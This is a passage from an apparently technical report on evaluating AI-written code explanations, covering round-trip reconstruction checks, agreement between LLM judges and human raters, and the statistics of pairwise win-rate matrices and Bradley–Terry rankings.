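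The sentence-by-sentence method checks whether each sentence gets names, types and behaviour right and whether it stays relevant. About 93% of its answers to these four questions were correct. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the errors were. If one answer in ten should have been "inconsistent", a checker that never found an error would still be right 90% of the time.

The final score is the share of questions with a favourable answer, so a false statement lowers the score less in a longer text. Explanation B has four sentences and therefore 16 questions. If its two false statements each get an unfavourable answer only on the question about behaviour, B scores 14/16, or 0.88. Adding four true sentences would raise its score to 30/32, or 0.94, without correcting anything. For explanations, the number of false statements is more informative than this average, and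 some errors matter more than others.

Other studies also found detection imperfect. *ETF* (2024) introduced a set of 411 labelled summaries by seven models, and a method that finds each program element mentioned in a summary and checks the summary's description of it. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right, was 73%. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared judges with human labels for specific errors in generated comments. For comments that ended early or left out details, the judges found many of the errors people marked but also raised many false alarms. One judging set-up found more errors than others mainly because it assigned more labels.

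None of these experiments makes a judge choose between a true text and a false one. No published study appears to have planted errors in code explanations and counted how often a pairwise judge picked the faulty version. The test would be simple to build. Changing "first" to "last" in explanation A gives a false version with the same length, style and layout:

> Returns the values in `xs` without repeats, keeping the last occurrence of each in the original order.

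A judge that understands `f` will prefer the true explanation to a copy with a planted error, whichever comes first. Pairing the true explanation with a longer, more polished false one would then show whether the judge still prefers the true one. Some of the errors should come from real explanations, since planted ones may be easier to spot.

### The round-trip check

Another approach tests the explanation without asking any judge for an opinion. A round-trip check rebuilds the code from the explanation and runs it:

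1. The explainer reads the original code and writes an explanation.
2. The researcher removes any code copied into the explanation.
3. A second model, or the same one in a new call, writes a program from the explanation without seeing the original code.
4. A computer runs the new program on tests that the original passes.

If the new program passes, the explanation probably conveyed what the code does. If it fails, the explanation may be false or incomplete, or the model that rebuilt the code may have made its own mistake.

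For `f`, a model that followed explanation B literally might write this:

```python
def g(xs): return [x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[i+1:]]
```

This function keeps an element only if its value does not occur later in the list. Given `[1, 2, 1]`, it returns `[2, 1]`, while `f` returns `[1, 2]`, so the test exposes B's error. But given `[1, 1, 2]`, both functions return `[1, 2]`, so a test suite with only such inputs would pass B.

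Comparing outputs cannot expose B's false claim about running time, because a linear-time program that keeps first occurrences returns the same lists of numbers as `f`, only faster. To check the claim, the researcher has to time `f` on lists of increasing length with no repeated values.

### Two forms of the check

HumanEvalExplain, introduced in *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), applies the check to 164 functions in each of six programming languages. The same model writes the explanation and rebuilds the code from it. The researchers delete any passage of 20 or more characters that the explanation shares with the code, and they limit the explanation to the length of the function's docstring, the description its original author wrote.

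GPT-4 rebuilt 64.6% of the Python functions correctly from its own explanations, compared with 86.6% from the original docstrings. Faulty explanations account for only part of the difference, because the docstrings also contain example inputs and outputs. Some models lost points because their explanations were too short or ran over the length limit and were cut off. StarCoder, an open model for code, scored zero because it wrote code instead of an explanation.

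Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, extended the method to real software projects. They replaced a few lines of a file with the model's description of them and had the same model fill in the missing code. They limited each description to 128 characters so that longer ones gained no advantage. They took three descriptions of each passage and counted how many led to code that passed the project's tests. They kept a passage only if deleting it changed the test results, which ruled out about 40% of the passages they sampled.

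In one example, Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a passage of code that updates a count when the oldest item leaves a window of recent items. One description worked, another described the update correctly but left out the condition for doing it, and the third was wrong. The passage scored one third, and readers can't tell from the score alone that one failure was an omission and the other a false statement.

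Surrounding code sometimes makes the missing lines obvious, so Allamanis and colleagues also measured how much the description helped:

lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate with an uninformative text

The uninformative text was a bare instruction to implement the missing code. On the HumanEval functions, Gemini Pro had a pass rate of 34.8% and a lift of 19.6 points, so it could rebuild about 15% of the functions without a description. PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, had a pass rate of 8.3% and a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help.

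Across the seven models tested on HumanEval, the round-trip score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ability to write code from ordinary task descriptions. This supports using the score to test a model's overall coding ability, but makes it less suitable for grading explanations, because a model that codes well can score well with mediocre explanations. The ranking of explainers would be fairer if one fixed model rebuilt the code from all their explanations, although this may still favour an explainer whose wording that model interprets well.

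### What the check misses

A passing explanation may be useless to a reader. Here is a paraphrase of `f`:

> Go through the list with a counter `i`. Keep the current element if it does not appear in the part of the list before position `i`.

A competent model could rebuild `f` from this text, but a student who already understands each operation would learn little about the code's overall purpose. In the extreme case, the explainer repeats the code. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely for ordinary models but warn that training a model on the round-trip score could cause it. Deleting copied passages removes verbatim repetition but not paraphrase.

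A strong code generator can also write correct code from a faulty explanation. Explanation B mentions removing duplicates, `enumerate` and a slice of the list. A model that has seen many functions of this kind may write the usual version, which keeps first occurrences, even though B says otherwise. The code generated from B would then pass every test. This may happen more often with better models, and especially with well-known benchmark functions, because the model may have memorized the solution.

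The researcher can measure the problem by planting errors in the explanations. If explanations with a reversed condition still lead to passing programs 30% of the time, a pass is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Telling the model to follow the text literally might reduce that rate. The lift helps with a different problem, which is that the model can write some functions without any explanation.

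The check also does not test statements that do not affect the rebuilt program's output, such as the reason for a design choice, the history of the code or advice on when to use it. A judge or a human reader still has to assess them.

### A study that reports both measures

In *FaithfulPersona*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated code explanations with both a round-trip check and a pairwise judge. Their benchmark, FaithfulPersonaCodeX, contains 169 Python solutions to programming-contest problems and 10 user profiles. Each profile consists of the questions one person asked on Stack Overflow. An explanation should be true to the code and suit that person's knowledge and interests.

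The DISCO method works in two stages. In the first, it writes an explanation, rebuilds the program from that explanation and runs some public tests. If the rebuilt program fails, a model analyses the failure and revises the explanation. In the second stage, DISCO writes a personalised explanation, and a model acting as the user rates it from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements. The output combines the two explanations.

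The main baseline, Self-Consistency, generates several explanations and ranks them to pick one. The researchers compared the two methods on the 102 programs in the test set. Pass@5 is the probability that at least one of five rebuilt programs passes all the private tests, which DISCO had not used during revision.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Pass@5, DISCO | Pass@5, Self-Consistency | Comparisons DISCO won |
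|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.15% | 26.45% | 61.08% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30.53% | 26.61% | About 89% |

DISCO led on both Pass@5 and share of wins. Its lead in Pass@5 was nearly the same with either model, 3.7 and 3.9 points, or about four programs out of 102, but its share of wins rose by 28 points from one model to the other. The judge's choices evidently depended on something that the round-trip check does not measure.

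The prompt told the judge to imagine being the programmer with the given question history and rank the explanations by which was "more helpful and informative to you". It included the problem and the correct code, but did not tell the judge to check whether the explanations were true. The 61.08% is therefore evidence of how well the explanations seemed to suit the reader, and only the Pass@5 scores are evidence of whether they were true.

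Even as a measure of fit, the win rate has several possible causes. DISCO's two parts average about 200 and 180 tokens, and a judge that favours length may reward the combination. DISCO had also revised its text to satisfy a model playing the user, and the judge's task is almost the same. In a published example, the revised text reminds readers of their "interest in data analysis, image processing, and task scheduling" and suggests using a contest puzzle about digits in data analysis. A judge looking for links to the profile will easily find them, whether or not the suggestion is useful. The round-trip check cannot assess the suggestion either, because the suggestion does not affect the code.

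Luo and colleagues do not name the judge model or say whether they showed it each pair of explanations in both orders. They report that DISCO lost about 3% of the comparisons with GPT-3.5-turbo, which leaves about 36% as ties, although the prompt does not include a tie as an option. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate rises from 61% to about 79%.

Win rates also varied between users, from 48% to 75% among the five of ten users the paper lists. The paper labels these as test-set results, but each matches a whole number of wins out of 67, the size of the validation set. The user with the highest rate had mostly asked about optimising algorithms, which is close to the subject of contest problems, while the user with the lowest had asked about machine-learning libraries.

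The Pass@5 result is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues say the check rebuilds the program from the explanation alone, but the only rebuilding prompt they print, from DISCO's first stage, also contains the full problem statement. If the final check used the same prompt, the model could have solved some problems without help from the explanation. They don't report a pass rate without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. DISCO also had the advantage of receiving test results while it revised. It scored 25.49% after one round, slightly below Self-Consistency, and 30.15% after four.

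Four professional developers rated explanations of 20 problems for usefulness, clarity and how well they captured the key idea, and DISCO came first on all three. This makes it less likely that DISCO's wins with the language-model judge reflect only the judge's biases, though people can also prefer longer explanations.

Reporting the judge's preference and the round-trip result for each pair would reveal more than separate totals. Suppose explainers P and Q each explain the same 200 functions, and on 60 of them exactly one of the two explanations passes the round-trip check. If the judge prefers the passing explanation on 33 of the 60, it does hardly better than the 30 expected by chance. P could still have a high overall win rate, but that rate would be little evidence of which explainer describes the code correctly.

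## How closely judges agree with human readers

A round-trip check shows whether an explanation conveys what the code does, but not whether a person would find it clear or useful. To test a judge on these qualities, researchers ask people to grade some of the same texts and compare the two sets of grades. The result depends on how they measure agreement and on what they ask people to look for.

### Measures of agreement

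The simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons on which the judge and a person give the same answer. It means little without the match that chance would produce. Two graders who guess between two explanations match 50% of the time, or 33% if they can also declare a tie. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is common. If the judge and a person each choose explainer P in 80% of comparisons, but for unrelated reasons, they still match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

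kappa = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

In this example, an observed match of 68% gives a kappa of 0, and a match of 84% gives 0.5.

For scores from 1 to 5, a measure of agreement should treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. One option is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently two graders' scores rise and fall together. A constant difference between the graders doesn't lower it. If a person scores four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though they gave no explanation the same score. This difference doesn't affect the ranking of explainers, but it makes the scores themselves misleading.

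Krippendorff's alpha takes such differences into account:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, disagreement is commonly measured as the squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement is the average for pairs of scores given to the same text, and expected disagreement is the average for all pairs of scores in the study. In the example with four explanations, these averages are 1 and 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71.

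Alpha also depends on how much the texts vary in quality, as two invented sets of scores show.

| Texts | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Identical scores | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of varied quality | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.87 |
| Five good ones | 4, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.25 |

In both rows, the graders differ by one point on two texts. Alpha is much lower in the second row only because its texts are so similar in quality that chance alone would produce little disagreement.

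Whichever measure researchers use, they need to know how well people agree with each other. If two programmers choose the same explanation in only 70% of pairs, a judge that matches one of them 70% of the time does as well as another programmer would. Vague instructions or careless raters can lower agreement between people, which makes this standard too easy for a judge to meet.

The rate at which people agree with each other is also a weak benchmark because a judge that usually sides with the majority can exceed it, even if its verdicts are no better than a typical person's. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%.

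### The 80% figure from general chat

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chat models' answers to 80 general questions. GPT-4 compared the same answers in both orders. The study defines agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person reach the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows the results for the first answer in each conversation.

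| Graders | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| A person and the majority vote | 81% | 90% |
| Two graders who guess | 33% | 50% |

The 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons (64%) in which both GPT-4 and the person named a winner. Since the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped, the 85% leaves out many of the pairs that were hardest for GPT-4 to judge. The published figures imply that GPT-4 and the person gave the same answer on only about a third of the other 484 comparisons.

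Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. A second test used votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 83% of comparisons, close to GPT-4's 87%. But excluding ties left only 51% of GPT-3.5's comparisons, against 63% of GPT-4's. With ties included, agreement fell to 54% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4.

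The majority-vote row gives a ceiling, because no grader can match individual people more often than the majority does. Without ties, the measured ceiling is 90%, and GPT-4 came within five points of it. With ties, GPT-4 was 15 points below the ceiling of 81%, though that ceiling is somewhat too high because each majority includes the person's own vote. A simple model gives nearly the same ceiling as the one measured without ties. Suppose each person independently picks the generally preferred answer with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.81 gives q = 0.89, which is how often a perfect predictor of the majority would match one person.

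GPT-4 also agreed with people more often when the gap between the two chat models was larger. Agreement on non-tied comparisons rose from about 70% when the models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when one was much better. For two models that explain code about equally well, agreement is therefore likely to be closer to 70% than to 85%.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or the reasoning may simply have been persuasive.

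Newer judges don't clearly do better on these questions. In Soumik's 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human votes less than 70% of the time, even with the longer prompt. The samples differ from those used in 2023, so small differences in agreement mean little. Disagreement between people also limits how much judges can improve. In the TRACE study, the best judges matched users' choices between code outputs only modestly more often than chance.

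None of these figures can be carried over to code explanations. Only ten of the 80 MT-Bench questions were about coding, and judging a code explanation requires checking it against the program, a step that isn't needed when comparing two travel blog posts. *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 20 sets of human annotations of language tasks. The models were reliable on some tasks, but their agreement with people varied substantially across datasets and models.

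### Two studies of code summaries

Code summaries are closer to explanations than chat answers are, and two studies of them reached nearly opposite conclusions about language-model judges. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo judged summaries fairly well, while Wang and colleagues advise against using a language-model judge alone for this task.

| | Study with GPT-4-turbo | Study with GPT-4o |
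|---|---|---|
| Functions | 198 | 50 |
| Summaries | 1,163 | 150 |
| Human ratings per summary | 3 | 2 |
| Writers of the summaries | Five models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4-turbo, and the original developers | 12 open models for code, with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters |
| Scores compared | Content, conciseness and fluency separately | One overall score |
| Agreement between people | Alpha of 0.81 (Java) and 0.69 (Python) on content | Correlation of 0.74 |
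| Agreement between judge and people | Alpha of 0.58 (Java) and 0.63 (Python) on content | Correlation of 0.25 |

Crupi and colleagues chose the longest functions in a public benchmark because a good summary matters most for long code. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated the summaries from 1 to 5, following written guidelines in which, for example, a 5 for fluency meant that a reader needed no special knowledge of the subject. The researchers compared the judge's scores with the median of the three human scores. The table gives the alphas.

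| Criterion | People, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Java | People, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo came close to human agreement only on the content of Python summaries. The real gap is probably larger than the table suggests, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and so easier to match. The reported results also come from the prompt, out of four, that gave GPT-4-turbo the best overall results on these same summaries. Adding the human raters' guidelines to that prompt made the judge worse. Its alpha for conciseness fell from 0.40 to 0.20 in Java and from 0.36 to 0.03 in Python.

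The low alphas for conciseness partly reflect how little the scores varied. Across the six sources of Java summaries, the average human score ranged only from 4.45 to 4.92 for conciseness, compared with 2.88 to 4.68 for content.

Although the judge agreed moderately with human readers on individual summaries, it ranked the sources in almost the same order as they did. The table shows the average content scores for Java.

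| Source of the summaries | People | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 3.81 |
| Developers | 2.97 | 3.26 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 3.51 |

GPT-4-turbo's ranking differs from the human ranking only in the last two places, which are reversed. Both rankings put GPT-4-turbo's own summaries first. GPT-4-turbo scored them 0.13 points higher than people did, compared with 0.63 points higher for CodeLlama 7B's summaries. This smaller gap is weak evidence against self-preference, because people scored GPT-4-turbo's summaries at 4.68, which left little room for a higher score.

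The smaller judges failed at the task. GPT-3.5-turbo reached an alpha of only 0.18 on Java content, and two CodeLlama models gave almost every summary a 4.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with human scores when it graded each summary separately. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the developer's summary, reached 0.48. GPT-4o reached 0.71 when it graded code translated from one programming language to another, so the difficulty was with the summaries. When GPT-4o compared pairs of summaries, its accuracy was 25%, which is below chance.

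### What 16% agreement means

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's "agreement" on pairs of summaries was 16% after they swapped the order of the summaries, which they treat as a sign of inconsistency. If "agreement" here means preferring the same summary in both orders, GPT-4o did so for only 16% of pairs.

The study's other figures rule this out. Suppose a judge gives the same outcome in both orders on a share c of pairs. On these pairs, both verdicts can be correct. On the rest, at most one of the two can be, because the correct outcome doesn't depend on the order. Therefore

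highest possible accuracy = c + (1 − c) / 2 = (1 + c) / 2

On code translation, the G-Eval method's reported agreement of 17.33% would limit its accuracy to 58.67%, but its reported accuracy is 64.67%. BatchEval, which scores texts in groups, also has a reported accuracy (65.33%) above its limit (60.67%).

The figures make sense if "agreement" means that the judge gave the same position label, such as "First", before and after the swap. A judge that keeps preferring the same text has to change its label when the texts are swapped, so low agreement is a good sign. Llama 2, one of the weakest judges in the study, had the highest agreement on all three tasks, up to 78.67% on translation, which is consistent with often choosing by position.

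On this reading, GPT-4o gave the same label in both orders for 16% of the summary pairs. For the other 84%, it either preferred the same summary both times or declared a tie only once. So position bias is unlikely to be the main reason for its low accuracy. GPT-4o seems to have disagreed with people about which summaries were better.

People's scores made about a third of the pairs ties. If GPT-4o never declared a tie, its 25% accuracy means that it chose the summary people preferred in roughly 37.5% of the remaining pairs and the other one in 62.5%. With only 50 functions, these percentages are uncertain. The pairwise results for other judges are also erratic. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, had the highest accuracy on summaries, 42%, although its separate scores correlated negatively with the human ones.

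### Why the two studies disagree

The pairwise format can't explain the conflict. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's even when it scored each summary separately, as the judges did in the study by Crupi and colleagues.

A narrower range of quality could be part of the reason, because less variation in quality lowers both alpha and correlation. Wang and colleagues used only open models for code, while the other study included GPT-4-turbo's summaries and developers' comments. A narrow range also lowers agreement between people, but the two human raters still had a correlation of 0.74. They saw clear differences between the summaries, which GPT-4o either failed to detect or scored differently.

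The most likely explanation is that people and the judge had different ideas of what a summary should be. Wang and colleagues describe a summary of a Java method that goes through the files in a directory. The summary named the classes involved and covered the filter, the error handling and a count printed in debug mode. People gave it 2.75 out of 5 because the task was to state the main function without such detail, while GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised its completeness. The researchers report that many models in their study explained code step by step when asked for a summary.

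The researchers suggest an ideal summary of one sentence, which says that the method filters out files that are not directories. Taken literally, this contradicts the long text, where the method processes those files. One of the two must be wrong, so even a human reference needs checking against the code.

Such overlong texts were rarer in the study by Crupi and colleagues, where even the least concise source of Java summaries averaged 4.45 for conciseness. Scoring content separately also helped, because extra detail could not lower a summary's content score. The success of ROUGE-L is consistent with this, because a long text shares only a small part of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE-L penalises step-by-step summaries without analysing the code.

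The two studies differ in so many ways that this explanation remains unproven. Scoring the 150 summaries from the GPT-4o study separately for content and conciseness would test it. If the explanation is right, the judge should agree with people much more on content than it did overall.

A judge that rewards detail may agree with human readers more often on code explanations than on summaries, because readers often want detail in an explanation that they would not want in a summary. It would still disagree with a reader who wants a short answer, such as a programmer who only needs to know what a function returns. The judge's prompt should therefore state how much detail the reader wants.

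A second language model is a poor substitute for a human check. On summaries, the scoring methods based on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 correlated with each other at 0.32 to 0.79, but none correlated with people above 0.25. The best judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues also agreed more with each other than with people.

### When people disagree with each other

More elaborate judging does not help much if the human ratings are unreliable. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-Judge, which has GPT-4o mini score the same text with several prompts. The model might score the text directly, reconsider its first score, or list the features that make a reference answer correct and check the text for them. SWE-Judge uses ten human-scored examples from each dataset to choose a combination of prompts, then averages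 their scores. The table compares SWE-Judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, with people's agreement with each other.

| Task | Two people | SWE-Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code (CoNaLa) | 0.257 | 0.241 |
| Writing code (Card2Code) | 0.305 | 0.351 |
| Repairing programs | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| Summarising code | 0.155 | 0.046 |

SWE-Judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other on every task except summaries, where the raters hardly agreed with each other either. The summary ratings come from the survey by Roy and colleagues. Crupi and colleagues considered these ratings for their own study but rejected them, partly because agreement on content was low (alpha of about 0.2). No judge can closely match several raters who disagree this much, so the gap on this dataset is weak evidence of how SWE-Judge would compare with careful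 raters.

Basic kappa also treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Correlation with the combined human ratings gives a somewhat better picture. On Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order the texts, SWE-Judge scored 0.36, a plain prompt 0.31 and ROUGE-L 0.18. Averaging all the prompts without choosing among them gave 0.30, slightly worse than the plain prompt, so SWE-Judge's improvement depended on using the ten human-scored examples to choose prompts.

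On this dataset, the plain judge did better than ROUGE-L, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. The summaries came from systems published in 2020 or earlier. If those systems wrote fewer step-by-step texts than current language models do, the reversal supports the idea that such texts caused the disagreement in Wang and colleagues' study.

### Feedback on students' programs

Judging feedback on a faulty program takes a similar skill to judging an explanation of code, because the judge has to check statements against a program. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) used 150 requests for help from an introductory programming course in Finland. GPT-3.5 had written feedback on each student's program, and an experienced programming teacher had assessed that feedback by answering three yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 then answered the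 same questions.

| Question about the feedback | GPT-4's match with the teacher | Match if every answer were yes | GPT-4's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention every real problem? | 75% | 55% | 0.48 |
| Does it mention at least one real problem? | 85% | 85% | 0.22 |
| Is it free of invented problems? | 71% | 52% | 0.40 |

GPT-4 matched the teacher most often on the second question, but that question also had the lowest kappa. The teacher answered yes for 127 of the 150 texts, so a judge that always answered yes would have matched the teacher as often as GPT-4 did.

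GPT-4 erred mostly by being too lenient. On the other two questions, it accepted about 95% of the feedback that the teacher accepted, but also about half of the feedback that the teacher rejected. It called 113 texts complete, compared with the teacher's 82. Koutcheme and colleagues conclude that such a judge should not approve individual pieces of feedback before students see them, but could help compare models or prompts over many texts.

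Judges can also err in the other direction, by reporting bugs that do not exist. Crupi and colleagues report that annotators found models doing this in another study by the same group, on 57 beginners' assignments.

Judges were also lenient in a larger and more recent test. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge each other's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback as correct, but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback as incorrect.

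A judge this lenient hides differences between systems even if it treats them all alike. Suppose explainer P gives correct feedback on 80% of programs and explainer Q on 50%. A judge that accepts 96% of correct feedback and 75% of incorrect feedback would accept

P: 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 75% = 91.8%

Q: 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 75% = 85.5%

P's lead shrinks from 30 points to about 6. The order is still correct, but with a few hundred programs, chance could easily reverse a smaller lead. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that sees no error in either text has to choose on other grounds, such as style or length.

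### Experts, learners and measured understanding

The human raters in these studies were mostly experts. The nine raters of summaries had a background in code summarisation, and an experienced teacher assessed the feedback. Experts are well suited to judging whether an explanation is true, because they can check it against the code, but less suited to judging whether a beginner can follow it, because they no longer easily see what beginners find hard.

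Learners can say what they find clear, but they may miss errors, and they may mark a correct explanation down for being short, as in the study by Leinonen and colleagues. A judge trained to match such ratings would learn to rate longer texts higher. A judge that matched experts might give a higher rating to a correct explanation that beginners couldn't follow.

Ratings of either kind record opinions about an explanation, not what the reader learned from it. Measuring understanding requires a task, such as having a student read one of the two explanations of `f`, without seeing the code, and predict the result for the list `[1, 2, 1]`. A student who relied on explanation A would correctly answer `[1, 2]`, while one who relied on explanation B would wrongly answer `[2, 1]` and might still have rated B as the clearer text. Stapleton and colleagues tested BLEU and ROUGE against understanding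 in this way. The same design would work for a judge, by checking whether readers of the explanation it prefers answer more questions correctly.

A researcher checking a judge should therefore first decide which of these standards the win rate is meant to reflect. The pairs that people grade should come from the explainers under study, because agreement is higher when the systems differ greatly. At least two people should grade each pair independently, or there will be no human agreement to compare with the judge's. With 100 pairs and 75% agreement, the standard error is 4.3 points, too large to distinguish a judge at 75% from one at 80%. With 400 pairs, it falls to 2.2 points.

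## What a win-rate matrix can and cannot show

A study with more than two explainers produces a win rate for each pair, and researchers usually arrange these in a matrix. The matrix below adds a third explainer, C, to the example of 200 functions, in which A had a win rate of 60% against B.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 69% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% |
| C | 31% | 40% | – |

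The cell in row A and column C means that A won 69% of its comparisons with C, with each tie counted as half a win. The cell in row C and column A is C's win rate against A, which must be 31% because the two add up to 100%. Each pair of explainers therefore gives one separate result, so three explainers give three results and ten give 45. Averaging each row gives 64.5% for A, 50% for B and 35.5% for C.

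A win rate does not show how large the wins were. A could win all 90 of its comparisons over B through slightly clearer wording and lose the other 50 because it made false statements, and many readers would then prefer B's explanations. A win rate also does not show whether either explainer is any good. If both wrote false explanations of every function, the judge could still prefer A's for 60% of them.

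The win rate also depends on the mix of code. Suppose A beats B in 75% of the comparisons on short functions and 45% on long ones. A sample with equal numbers of each gives A a win rate of 60%, but a sample with 10% short functions gives 48%, which puts B ahead.

A row average also depends on which opponents are included. Suppose the researcher adds a fourth explainer, D, and A beats it on 60% of functions while B beats it on 95%. The averages become 63% for A and 65% for B, although A still beats B when the judge compares them directly.

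Another judge, or a prompt that puts completeness before truth, could produce a different matrix from the same texts. A new set of texts from the same explainers could also change the matrix. For example, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent random numbers, but the uncompressed model alone came first with shared random numbers.

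### Sampling error

Another 200 functions of the same kind would give a somewhat different win rate. To estimate how different, the researcher scores each function 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses. With 90 wins, 60 ties and 50 losses, the scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.406. The standard error is 0.406 / √200, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval for A's win rate against B is 60% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points.

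Treating the 400 verdicts as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 4.8 points, which is too narrow. The two verdicts on a function tend to agree because they concern the same pair of texts, so here 400 verdicts carry about as much information as 291 independent ones. If the judge often chooses by position, the two verdicts tend to disagree and the interval is too wide. Counting functions instead of verdicts is correct in both cases. If many functions come from the same project, the project may be the better unit, because an explainer that explains one of its functions wrongly may also explain the others wrongly.

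A researcher can also work out the sample size in advance. Without ties, the number of functions needed to tell a win rate w from 50% is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%.

| True win rate | Functions needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 90 |
| 60% | about 200 |
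| 55% | about 785 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the sample needed to detect it. A study of 200 functions can usually detect a lead like A's over B but will usually miss a true win rate of 55%.

Large matrices need a stricter significance threshold. If ten explainers were equally good, a 5% threshold would still mark two or three of the 45 cells as significant on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of cells. This widens the interval for A against B from 5.6 to 9.4 points each way, which puts its lower end just above 50%. Researchers need this correction if they pick the most striking cell after seeing the results, but not if they chose a single comparison beforehand.

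### From a matrix to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns a matrix into a ranking by giving each explainer a single strength, s. It then predicts every win rate from the difference between two strengths:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The example matrix fits the model exactly, with strengths of 0.41 for A, 0 for B and −0.41 for C. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70 points.

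Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. If the matrix is complete and every cell covers the same number of functions, the model always ranks explainers in the same order as their row averages. It is more useful when some pairs are missing or have fewer comparisons, because it can rank explainers that were never compared directly. It can also combine scores from pointwise judging. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) compared this use of the model with averaging the scores. The Bradley–Terry ranking did significantly better when the judge was a small open model, but the two methods performed about equally when the judge was an OpenAI model.

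Some matrices do not fit any set of strengths. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, as before, but C beats A 55% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no single ranking can represent. The fitting program still returns one:

| Comparison | Win rate in the matrix | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 51.7% |
| B against C | 60% | 51.7% |
| A against C | 45% | 53.3% |

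The fitted ranking puts A first, B second and C last, although the judge preferred C to A more often than not. Every fitted win rate is 8.3 points from the observed one. A reader who sees only the ranking would conclude that the three explainers are nearly equal and miss two clear differences. Printing the largest gap between fitted and observed win rates reveals the problem.

A cycle can appear even when the judge's rankings are coherent on every function. Suppose it ranks the explainers A, B, C on a third of the functions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the functions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this kind of mixture as an explanation for apparent inconsistency in language models' choices. If the three groups correspond to kinds of code, such as string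 handling, numerical work and database queries, the researcher should publish a separate matrix for each.

### How often judges' preferences are non-transitive

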